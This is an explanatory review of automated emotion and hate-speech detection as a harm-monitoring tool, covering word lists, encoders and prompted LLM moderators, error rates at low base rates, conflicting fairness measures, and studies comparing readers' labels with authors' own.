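# Automated emotion and hate detection as a harm-monitoring tool: how it misreads dialect, sarcasm, religion and politics

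## How software labels emotion and hate in a post

Automated emotion and hate detection uses software to label writing as, for example, "angry", "toxic" or "hateful". It grew with social media, where people post far more than any staff could read. An emotion classifier labels a text with emotions such as anger or joy. A hate-speech classifier sorts texts by whether they attack people for a group identity such as race or religion. Some tools instead return a toxicity score from 0 to 1, meant to estimate how likely readers are to find a comment rude or abusive. Organisations that monitor for harm use all of these to find people and content that may need attention, so it matters how often the tools are wrong and whose posts they mislabel.

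### From text to action

One tweet in a standard research collection reads, "well my day started off great the mocha machine wasn't working @ mcdonalds". Annotators labelled it with anger, disgust, joy and sadness. *SpanEmo* (Alhuzali and Ananiadou, 2021), the paper that introduced a popular emotion classifier of the same name, explains the mixture by finding joy in the first half and negative emotions in the second. Many readers would read "great" as sarcastic and leave out the joy label. Hardly anyone would consider the author a threat, despite the anger label.

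A cleaning program typically first puts the tweet in lower case and replaces user names and links with placeholders. The classifier usually receives no information about who wrote the tweet, whom it addresses or what was said earlier in the conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a study of Google's toxicity scorer, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that most classifiers of that scorer's period scored text in isolation. The classifier then returns a score for each label. Suppose it gives the tweet 0.62 for anger and 0.55 for joy. The operator has chosen a threshold, the score above which the system applies a label. At a threshold of 0.5, the system labels the tweet both angry and joyful, at 0.6 only angry, and at 0.7 neither.

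The label then goes to the people or systems that act on it. A platform's moderator may find the tweet in a queue of suspect posts, or the system may hide it before any moderator looks. An analyst at a monitoring firm may get an alert with the author's name on it, and a researcher may get a neighbourhood total that includes it as one more angry tweet. Unless they open the tweet, none of them will know about the coffee machine.

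### Word lists, encoders and prompts

The oldest way to produce the scores is to count words. A standard word list is Mohammad and Turney's *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (2011), for which crowdworkers judged how strongly English words go with each of eight emotions. It links 4,463 of its 14,182 words to at least one emotion, and the simplest programs count the matches in a text. In *Hell Hath No Fury?* (2021), Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson found "machine" listed under trust, so the broken mocha machine would add a point for trust. They also found "mosque" under anger and "lesbian" under disgust and sadness. The crowdworkers had judged words without seeing them in a sentence, and Zad and colleagues suspect that the questions nudged them towards finding an association. Correcting the list by hand helped only modestly, raising a combined accuracy measure from 0.44 to 0.48 out of 1 on a test with fairy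 tales.

*Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2020) distinguishes words whose core meaning conveys an emotion from words that merely connote one. The NRC list deliberately includes both, so part of the trouble is inherent in the method. *Tweet Emotion Dynamics* (2022), which used the list to study emotion words in American and Canadian tweets, cautions against treating its counts as a measure of how people feel and against applying them to individuals without extreme care.

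A fine-tuned encoder is a smaller language model trained on labelled examples for one classification task. The starting point is usually BERT, a Google model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "great" can have different numbers in different tweets. SpanEmo gives BERT the names of eleven emotions followed by the tweet, and BERT computes numbers for every word in both. A small extra network then reduces each word's numbers to a single score. The output is the scores for the emotion names, each converted to a value between 0 and 1.

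Training compares these scores with the labels human annotators gave to 6,838 English tweets and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Part of the penalty for errors is the sum of exp(*w* − *r*) over pairs of labels, where *w* is the score of an emotion the annotators left out and *r* is the score of one they chose. This penalty rises steeply when a wrong label outscores a right one. SpanEmo's handling of "wasn't working" comes from BERT's general training and from those tweets.

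Google researchers later published a larger training set in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which 82 raters labeled 58,009 Reddit comments. The raters, all native English speakers from India, marked the emotions they thought the writer was expressing, without knowing a comment's author or forum. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and at least three for 31%. The words most distinctive of angry comments were two forms of the f-word, "hate", "angry" and "dare". In the released data a placeholder replaces religious terms, so a model fine-tuned on it gets almost no examples that name a faith. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) still uses 36,308 of the comments, of which 12,823 are neutral and only 39 express grief.

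A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can classify a post on instruction, with no task-specific training. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a prompt of one short paragraph to turn an LLM into a classifier. The prompt tells the model to act as a social media moderator, gives the definition of "rude" that the social network Bluesky uses in its own moderation, asks for a yes or a no, and ends with the post. To look for threats, the researchers swapped in a different definition. This method has no visible score or threshold, and the wording of the definition does much to determine which posts are flagged, as a threshold does in other systems. Some posts got no answer because the provider's own content filter blocked them, and the researchers counted each block as a yes.

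### Six emotions or twenty-seven

The set of labels limits what any of these methods can find. Most sets are based on psychologists' lists of basic emotions. Paul Ekman's list, which grew out of work on facial expressions, has six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik added anticipation and trust, and the NRC lexicon uses all eight. GoEmotions has 27 emotion labels, plus "neutral" for everything else. The 27 are admiration, amusement, anger, annoyance, approval, caring, confusion, curiosity, desire, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, fear, gratitude, grief, joy, love, nervousness, optimism, pride, realization, relief, remorse, sadness and surprise.

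Developers often merge the finer categories because classifiers do better with fewer labels, but merging changes what "anger" means. When Demszky and colleagues reduce their 27 labels to Ekman's six, annoyance and disapproval both become anger. They define disapproval as having or expressing an unfavourable opinion, so a calm comment against a new tax would count as anger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion classifiers on tweets from Los Angeles. They mapped the same labels onto seven categories and put disapproval under sadness. Either choice is defensible, but an official who receives a chart of anger in some population cannot tell from the chart which one was used.

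### Emotion, sentiment, toxicity and hate speech

Emotion labels describe the feeling a text expresses. Sentiment labels are coarser and record only whether the text is positive, negative or something in between. Toxicity is mostly about manners. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity scorer Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech depends on the target. The policy of LlamaGuard 3, a moderation model from Meta, defines it as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics" (quoted in *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang, 2026).

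A post can easily have one of these properties without the others. The mocha tweet expresses irritation but isn't rude to anyone. A widow's post cursing the hospital where her husband died is angry and would probably get a high toxicity score, but it attacks no group. A courteous essay arguing that members of some religion should be barred from public office may contain no detectable emotion, but many hate-speech policies would forbid it.

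Even so, people who build and use these systems often substitute one property for another, largely for convenience. Perspective was free, took plain text and returned a single number. Hartmann and colleagues found researchers who asked about hate speech or political incivility, answered with the toxicity score, and never mentioned the mismatch. The makers of emotion tools have invited similar substitutions. Demszky and colleagues list the detection of harmful online behaviour among the uses of emotion recognition, and Mohammad and Turney's page for the NRC lexicon mentions work on hate speech and cyberbullying. Substitution is also hard to avoid because annotators can mark swearing or anger in seconds but cannot mark what the author of a post will go on to do.

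### Counting the errors

Suppose annotators read 1,000 posts and find anger in 100 of them, and a classifier then labels the same posts. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Annotators found anger | Annotators found no anger |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier applied "anger" | 70 | 90 |
| Classifier did not | 30 | 810 |

The false positive rate is the share of posts without anger that the classifier labelled angry, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of angry posts that it missed, 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of angry posts that it found, 70%. Precision is the share of its "anger" labels that were right, 70 of 160, or 44%. So a classifier can correctly label nine in ten posts without anger and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, and no threshold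 removes both kinds of error unless every angry post scores higher than every post without anger.

All of these figures are calculated as if the annotators' reading were correct. The GoEmotions labels record the emotions that readers perceived. In some other collections the writers labelled their own messages, as with the 33 million messages from the app Vent that *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) compares with GoEmotions.

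Judged against the readers' labels, the encoder that Demszky and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.66 on anger, so roughly two of every three "anger" labels were wrong. Dorn and colleagues ran the different methods on the same 875 tweets and averaged the results over emotions. The NRC word list had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.18, SpanEmo 0.33 and 0.82, an encoder trained on GoEmotions 0.45 and 0.52, and the LLM GPT-4o-mini 0.55 and 0.70. Another LLM, a small Llama model, did about as badly as the word list. Dorn and colleagues treated an emotion as present at any score of 0.05 or more, a very low threshold that probably explains part of SpanEmo's high recall and poor precision. The LLMs in the test are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

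LLMs did considerably better when Chou and colleagues asked them to apply Bluesky's rules on rudeness, intolerance and threats. Across seven models, recall ranged from 72% to 98% and the false positive rate from almost zero to 9%. However, the harmless posts in that test were mostly random posts from the network, which are easier to recognize as harmless than heated or sarcastic ones.

### From Perspective API to prompted models

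Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, was the default tool in this field for most of a decade. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day for publishers such as the *New York Times* and for academics. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day of service will be 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and will not directly help users migrate.

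Hartmann and colleagues examined how reliance on Perspective had affected research and found 241 papers that used or studied it. Social scientists used it to measure online discourse in 50 of them, developers used it to filter LLM training text in 29, and researchers used it to evaluate or probe LLMs in 61. Its scores had no fixed meaning. Jigsaw had scaled them against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real forum, and researchers converted them into verdicts using cut-offs, such as 0.7, that they often failed to report or justify. In one study they cite, the scores were poor at identifying incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

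Perspective also changed without notice. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023 with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Rescoring changed the order of a published safety ranking of 37 language models. Some developers filtered training text with Perspective and then graded the finished models with it, so the filter's mistakes looked like successes in the grading. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets for others to study. They also caution that it beat academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors have had no comparable scrutiny.

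The successors are mostly LLMs that take a moderation policy as written text. Chance and Chang describe four that reach a decision in different ways. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each of its categories, including hate and harassment, but OpenAI does not disclose the cut-off it uses. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy along with the post and computes the probability of a "yes" when asked whether the post breaks the policy. Chance and Chang's tests used a cut-off of 0.5. LlamaGuard 3 returns safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazards. The Allen Institute's WildGuard gives yes-or-no answers without naming a category, so a user can't tell whether it flagged a post for hate or for something else.

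People can read and debate a written policy, which they could never do with Perspective's internal weights, but some of the old weaknesses remain. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. They also note that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as hate, usually with no record of earlier versions.

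Platforms have nonetheless adopted LLMs quickly. In 2025 Meta described LLMs "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", in a report quoted by the radio station WYSU (2025), and said it was using them to screen out posts unlikely to break its rules. A harmful post screened out by mistake may never reach a reviewer. By mid-2026 LLMs had replaced half of the company's human review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta maintains that AI "doesn't replace human judgment", in a statement carried by RTÉ. However, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the company's own review body, the Oversight Board, describes AI systems as still weak on sarcasm, humour and coded language.

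Platforms use these labels to choose which posts to remove, hide or send to a moderator. Government agencies and schools use the labels to look for people who might harm themselves or others. Researchers use them to describe the mood or hostility of whole communities, such as a neighbourhood or an electorate.

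## The case for emotion as a warning sign, and the arithmetic of false alarms

Automated detection exists mainly because there is too much for people to read. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied one day on Twitter, 21 September 2022, when users posted about 375 million tweets. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. Those shares amount to roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, about 11,000 of them violent.

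Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest, and several that openly called for mass violence against protected groups were still up. Tonneau and colleagues cite research that links online hate to worse mental health and to violence, including attacks on refugees in Germany and the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Finding even part of this material early with software might prevent serious harm, which is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms, but it doesn't settle whether emotion labels help to find it.

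### Anger and tension as clues

Abusive writers are often angry or disgusted, so a classifier that recognises those emotions might be better at recognising abuse. In *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020) tested this by training one network on both tasks, switching at random between tweets labelled for abuse and tweets labelled for emotion. The tasks shared part of the network, so what it learned about emotional language could help it detect abuse. Its F1 score was 76.0 out of 100 on offensive tweets and 79.6 on racist and sexist ones, compared with 74.4 and 78.3 for the best network trained on abuse alone. Both gains were statistically significant. The joint network flagged a tweet about "a religion of uneducated morons" that the other had missed, and it did not flag one that thanked somebody for "a lil bit of sweetness on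 this brutal world".

The improvement is small, and the networks predate today's LLMs, which may pick up the same clues without any emotion labels. Emotion also had only a tenth of the weight in training. When emotion is the main signal, the results are much worse. Shelnutt (2021), in the undergraduate thesis *Applying Emotional Analysis for Automated Content Moderation*, used the NRC word list and a swear-word filter to moderate 159,687 Wikipedia comments. The program rejected comments that contained swearing or too many words linked to anger, disgust or fear. It rejected 15,315 toxic comments and 15,487 harmless ones, and let 14,142 toxic ones through. By the same counts, a program that rejected nothing would have been 81.55% accurate, slightly better than the 81.45% Shelnutt reports.

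A later paper, *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), used an LLM to label the emotions in hate speech and also found a strong association with anger. That association doesn't mean that most anger is hateful. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) examined ragebait, posts that provoke outrage, on Japanese-language X. Replies to ragebait and quotes of it contained more anger, fear and disgust than reactions to other posts. An anger classifier would therefore tend to flag people who responded to ragebait.

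Hate speech can fall while anger rises. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025), 103 people discussed abortion on a simulated social network, and some of them saw a dashboard showing the emotions in their own or other people's comments. The dashboards reduced hate speech but increased expressions of anger, fear and sadness, though the effects were modest. A monitor who counted angry comments would have concluded that the discussion was getting worse.

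The best evidence of prediction comes from a 2018 task called Conversations Gone Awry, in which software reads an online discussion one comment at a time and must raise an alarm before anyone makes a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes two uses, alerting moderators and warning people that the reply they are drafting may inflame the discussion. The leading model on this task is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, tested it on debates from the Reddit forum Change My View, half of which ended in an attack. The model warned of 76.1% of the attacks but also raised an alarm in 34.3% of the debates that stayed civil.

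Kim and colleagues then had the system generate ten possible next replies before raising an alarm, and wait if more than seven of them would lower the tension. False alarms fell to 26.7% of civil debates, but the share of attacks the system caught also fell, to 68.4%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged at 70.9%. Nine volunteers who played the same game raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil debates in their second round, compared with 36.2% for the original model on the same sample, but they caught only 55.6% of the attacks.

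On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at a lower level of tension than the model did, by the model's own estimates. They seem to have been better at telling which tense moments would pass. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms and after only 24% of theirs. So hostile language helps predict what comes next, but much of the hostility fades by itself. The model also uses everything in the text, not only emotion, and the harm it predicts is a rude comment.

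### From angry words to likely harm

Anyone who treats an angry post as a sign of danger infers that the words express anger, that the author feels it, that the feeling reflects hostility towards some group, and that the hostility makes harm likely.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured the first two. They asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland for their own social media posts with pictures, the events behind them, and the emotions they had felt and expressed. Other people then read a sample of the posts and guessed the emotions. Their guesses matched the posters' account of the expressed emotion with an average F1 of 0.47, and 0.44 for anger. F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where readers understood the event best and 0.34 in the quarter where they understood it least. Even a reader who identified every expressed emotion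 correctly would sometimes be wrong about what the poster felt, because the main emotion felt differed from the main one expressed in 10% of posts, and in 13% of angry ones. Posters also tended to leave out negative feelings, so a person can be furious and still write a calm post.

Inferring someone's attitude towards a group from the emotion in their post can produce both false alarms and misses. Suppose a man writes, "They burned our mosque down and the police just shrugged. I'm shaking with rage." A monitor searching for anger would flag the post, although he is angry at an injustice and attacks no group. The same search would miss a neighbour's bigoted post, "Lovely morning! Another of those families has moved out and the street smells better already :)", if an emotion classifier labelled it joyful, as it probably would.

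Real data contain similar cases. One tweet in Rajamanickam and colleagues' collection tells two women to shut up and ends with a smiley, and the annotators labelled it sexist. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) includes the test sentence "Trans people are sick and need help, not acceptance". Its correct label is hateful, although the wording is calm and even sounds concerned. The correct label for a sentence that swears about hating Mondays is non-hateful.

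The evidence is weakest for inferring harm from attitude. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) points out that most platform rules on abuse depend on the author's intent, which models cannot reliably infer from a short text. In one of its examples, the encoder ToxicBERT flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. A current LLM would probably recognise the exaggeration, but it couldn't tell from that sentence whether the writer had ever hit a flatmate. Sincere hatred is also a poor predictor of violence. If even 1% of the 225,000 hateful tweets a day came before a physical attack, there would be more than 2,000 such attacks every day.

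### One harmful post in a thousand

Even a system that makes few mistakes has trouble when harmful posts are rare. Suppose it scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. It finds 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |

Of the 20,780 flags, 800 are correct. That is a precision of 3.8%, or about 25 false alarms for every correct flag. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

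Researchers have measured gaps in false positive rates between dialects. If the rate is 4% for one group's posts, but harm is just as rare in that group and recall is the same, a million of its posts produce 39,960 false alarms, and precision falls to about 2%.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With *p* for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive rate:

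Precision = (*p* × TPR) / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

When *p* is very small, most flags are false alarms. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false positive rate would have to drop from 2% to 0.08%.

Spam filters show that automatic flagging can work when the target is common. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested an encoder that wrongly flagged only 0.82% of legitimate text messages. With spam at 5% of all messages, about 86% of its flags were correct. The table below applies the formula to that filter and to two of the systems above. It then recalculates their precision for targets as rare as the harmful posts in the example, assuming the same error rates.

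| System | False positive rate | Base rate in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*) | 0.82% | 5% | 86% | 11% |
| Warning of personal attacks, with the waiting step (Kim and colleagues) | 26.7% | 50% | 72% | 0.3% |
| Emotion words and swear-word filter (Shelnutt) | 11.9% | 18% | 50% | 0.4% |

Published test results are therefore a poor guide to performance on a real platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day on Twitter, tested public hate-speech classifiers on random tweets and on standard academic collections. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. In the later audit, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall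 in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, found most of the hate only by also flagging many posts that were not hateful. The wrong flags with the highest scores went mainly to swearing and aggressive posts that attacked no protected group, which suggests that the classifiers were partly detecting anger.

Small error rates add up for the people being monitored. If errors fell at random, a false positive rate of 2% would give someone who wrote 35 harmless posts about an even chance of being flagged at least once. At 4%, it would take only 17 posts. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier that misreads someone's dialect or sense of humour will keep misreading it, so some people will get many false flags and others none.

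### Why measures of fairness conflict

A monitoring agency might try to be fair by promising that its flags are equally reliable for every group and that harmless people in every group run the same risk of a flag. It usually can't keep both promises when harm is more common in one group than in another.

Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while studying COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

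The proof takes a few lines. Out of all cases, a share *p* × TPR are correct flags and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR are wrong ones. If PPV stands for precision, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, every term on the right is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), so their false positive rates must differ. For example, 1% of posts might be harmful in group A and 2% in group B.

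| What the system equalises | Result for group A | Result for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (50%) and recall (80%) | False positive rate 0.8% | False positive rate 1.6% |
| False positive rate (1%) and recall (80%) | Precision 45% | Precision 62% |

In the first row, a harmless post from group B is twice as likely to be flagged. In the second row, a flag on a member of group A is more often wrong. Only a system that raises no false alarms avoids both disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova summarises, proved a similar result for scores. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score cannot correspond to the same probability of harm in every group while also having the same average across groups for harmless members and the same average across groups for harmful members.

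A vendor can't use this result to excuse every gap in false positive rates, because the proof applies only where base rates differ. In the earlier example, harm was equally rare in both groups, so there was no mathematical need for the group with the 4% false positive rate to have lower precision as well. Measured base rates also depend on annotators. If they wrongly mark harmless posts in a dialect as hateful, the dialect appears to contain more hate, and a detector's wrong flags on those posts count as correct. An audit that uses those labels would understate the gap in false positive rates.

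The measure that matters depends on who is affected. For a person who has done nothing wrong, it is the false positive rate in their group, which is their chance of being wrongly flagged. An official deciding whether to question someone over a flag needs the precision for that person's group. For anyone worried about a missed attack, it is the false negative rate, which is 20% in the example, or 200 harmful posts missed.

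Whether the correct flags justify the false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. At 15 times, the 800 correct flags in the example would justify 12,000 false alarms, but the system raises 19,980, so acting on every flag would do more harm than good. The answer changes if each correct flag prevents a massacre, or if a false alarm takes only a few seconds of a moderator's time.

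### When flags only order a queue

Defenders of the tools reasonably reply that a flag doesn't have to be the final decision on a post. If software only decides which posts a person reads first, a false alarm wastes a little time and harms nobody.

An audit by Tonneau and colleagues supports this reply. It found that about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, so reviewers who start at the top will find hate far faster than by reading at random. They also simulated a queue that ranked tweets by both hatefulness and early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. With the company's reported number of moderators, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that so much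 hate remains online because of how platforms spend their money, and that detection is good enough for platforms to do much better.

That result is about protecting audiences. Someone who wants to find attackers needs the posts themselves, including threats that only a dozen followers see. A ranking by engagement would put those threats near the bottom. *HateDay* counted posts instead, and found that people would have to review at least 10% of everything posted to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets. In English, that meant 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages.

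So the first requirement is enough reviewers with enough time. At one minute per flag, the 20,780 flags in the example would take about 346 hours to review. At Twitter's volume in 2022, the same error rates would produce 7.8 million flags a day, enough to occupy some 16,000 full-time reviewers. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* warns of alarm fatigue, in which staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore alerts, including the real ones.

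Reviewers must also be much better than the software at recognising harmless posts. Suppose they uphold 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false alarms, which gives 720 correct flags and 1,998 wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of the people they act against have then done nothing wrong. For nine in ten upheld flags to be right, reviewers could uphold only about 80 of the 19,980 false alarms, or 0.4%. That is hard to achieve if they see the same isolated text as the classifier, don't know the dialect, or trust the score. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews of each post, along with training and clear guidelines.

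Good reviewers cannot correct for software that selects posts unfairly. If two groups break the rules equally often but the software scores one group's posts higher, reviewers will read more of that group's posts. They will then find and punish more of its violations, even if they never make a mistake.

The reply also holds only if nothing happens to the author before a person reads the post. It fails if the system hides the post in the meantime, adds the flag to a file on the author or alerts the police. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of how to adapt hate-speech classifiers to new data, calls its classifiers unsuitable for punishing anyone automatically. It lists requirements for real deployment, including separate tests for subgroups and dialects, an appeal process and meaningful human oversight. An appeal can help someone wrongly flagged, but neither appeals nor review will find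 the 200 harmful posts that the system missed, because those posts never enter the queue.

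## Labelling studies: whether readers can tell what an author felt

A classifier trained on readers' labels will copy the readers' mistakes about what authors felt, and a test that uses the same kind of labels can't reveal them. The direct way to find those mistakes is to ask the authors. Most researchers use outside annotators instead, partly because genuine posts labelled by their writers are hard to collect, as *Donate or Create?* (2025) notes.

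### Asking the authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. For each post, the users ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, choosing from the 27 GoEmotions labels plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of those. Five LLMs, all now long out of date, got the same instructions. They were versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5.

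The table compares each set of readers with the authors' own labels. The figures are averages over the emotions, and the last column shows the results after the researchers merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 labels | F1, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who matched the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
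| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Even the matched readers identified less than a third of the emotions the authors reported, and most of the labels they applied were not ones the author had chosen. Some of these errors came from confusing similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, but merging similar labels removed only some of the errors. The LLMs identified more of the authors' emotions than the matched readers did, with no gain in precision. Authors called 6.3% of their posts neutral, while the LLMs' majority vote was neutral for only 0.1%.

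Individual annotators who shared the author's demographics had slightly higher average recall than the others (0.39 compared with 0.35), but the difference in precision was not statistically significant. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race changed their scores by a statistically significant but practically negligible amount. Age, gender and race are crude substitutes for knowing how a particular person talks, so these results don't rule out larger gains from annotators who know the author's community well.

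Readers did best when a post used explicit wording, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Anger, love and sadness were among the easier emotions to identify, and relief, realization and approval among the hardest. Li and colleagues found three patterns in the posts that readers got badly wrong. Some had few emotional cues, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", whose author reported love, excitement and optimism. A considerable number came from Reddit discussions that readers couldn't see in full. Many others were full of emotional language, but their authors had labelled them "neutral". This last pattern is the most worrying for text monitoring, because the software would flag posts whose authors reported no emotion.

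Authors can mislabel their own posts too. The researchers judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels had no reasonable connection with the post, but kept them in the analysis because outsiders can't check what a person felt. Authors were also labelling what a post expressed, which Bagdon and colleagues found sometimes differs from what the poster felt. Readers' labels could therefore be even further from authors' feelings than from authors' labels.

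### What an agreement score of 0.21 means

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, made a similar comparison in customer service. They had 179 people, mostly in their early twenties, play customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecom companies. The participants were told they were writing to chatbots, but a hidden human operator wrote every reply and tried to steer each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat. Three outside annotators labelled one chat per participant, 838 messages in total. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

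Alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the labels match no better than they would if shuffled at random among the messages. When a message can have several labels, a partial match counts as partial disagreement. If a participant ticks anger and annoyance and the annotator ticks only anger, they share one label out of two, so the disagreement is one half. An alpha of 0.21 means that participants and annotators disagreed 79% as much as they would have by chance, not that 21% of the labels were right.

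The correction for chance matters because most emotions are rare. Suppose an author marks 10 of 100 posts as angry, a reader also marks 10, and they have four in common. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither marked, which is 88% of the posts and sounds impressive. But two people who each picked ten posts at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Li and colleagues used, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

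κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Li and colleagues' kappas between readers and authors ran from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, review criticisms of kappa, alpha and similar measures, including that they are highly sensitive to unbalanced labels and do not allow comparisons across experiments. The contrast within the customer-service study is more informative. Its annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another about gratitude (kappa 0.96), probably because they could look for "thank you". But of the messages that the writer or the annotator labelled as grateful, both did so in only 28%, and only the annotator did in 56%. People thank a chatbot out of habit. For anger, the overlap was 23%.

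Developers commonly cite agreement among annotators as evidence that a training set is good. The gratitude result suggests that annotators can agree because they all respond to the same word, and still be wrong about what the writer felt.

Part of the gap in this study probably comes from the participants. They had no training in labelling, they were acting out a scenario, and they labelled the first chat only after finishing all twelve, which took about an hour and a half. Those conditions could lower alpha even if the annotators read every message perfectly.

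### More context, newer models

Bagdon and colleagues found that readers judge an author's emotions better when they understand the event behind the post. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the US and the UK. A chatbot asked each writer guiding questions and assembled the answers into a story of about 95 words. Five strangers read each of 500 stories and labelled the writer's emotions. Their average F1 was 0.45 across negative emotions and 0.47 across positive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and 0.50, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.50 and 0.48.

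These scores are higher than those for social media posts, though the label sets differ, so the comparison is rough. LLMs now guess a writer's negative emotions at least as well as a stranger does. They were weaker on positive emotions when Sun and colleagues averaged the scores story by story, with 0.49 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT against 0.62 for people. Matching a stranger is a low standard, and monitoring software rarely gets as full an account of events as these stories give.

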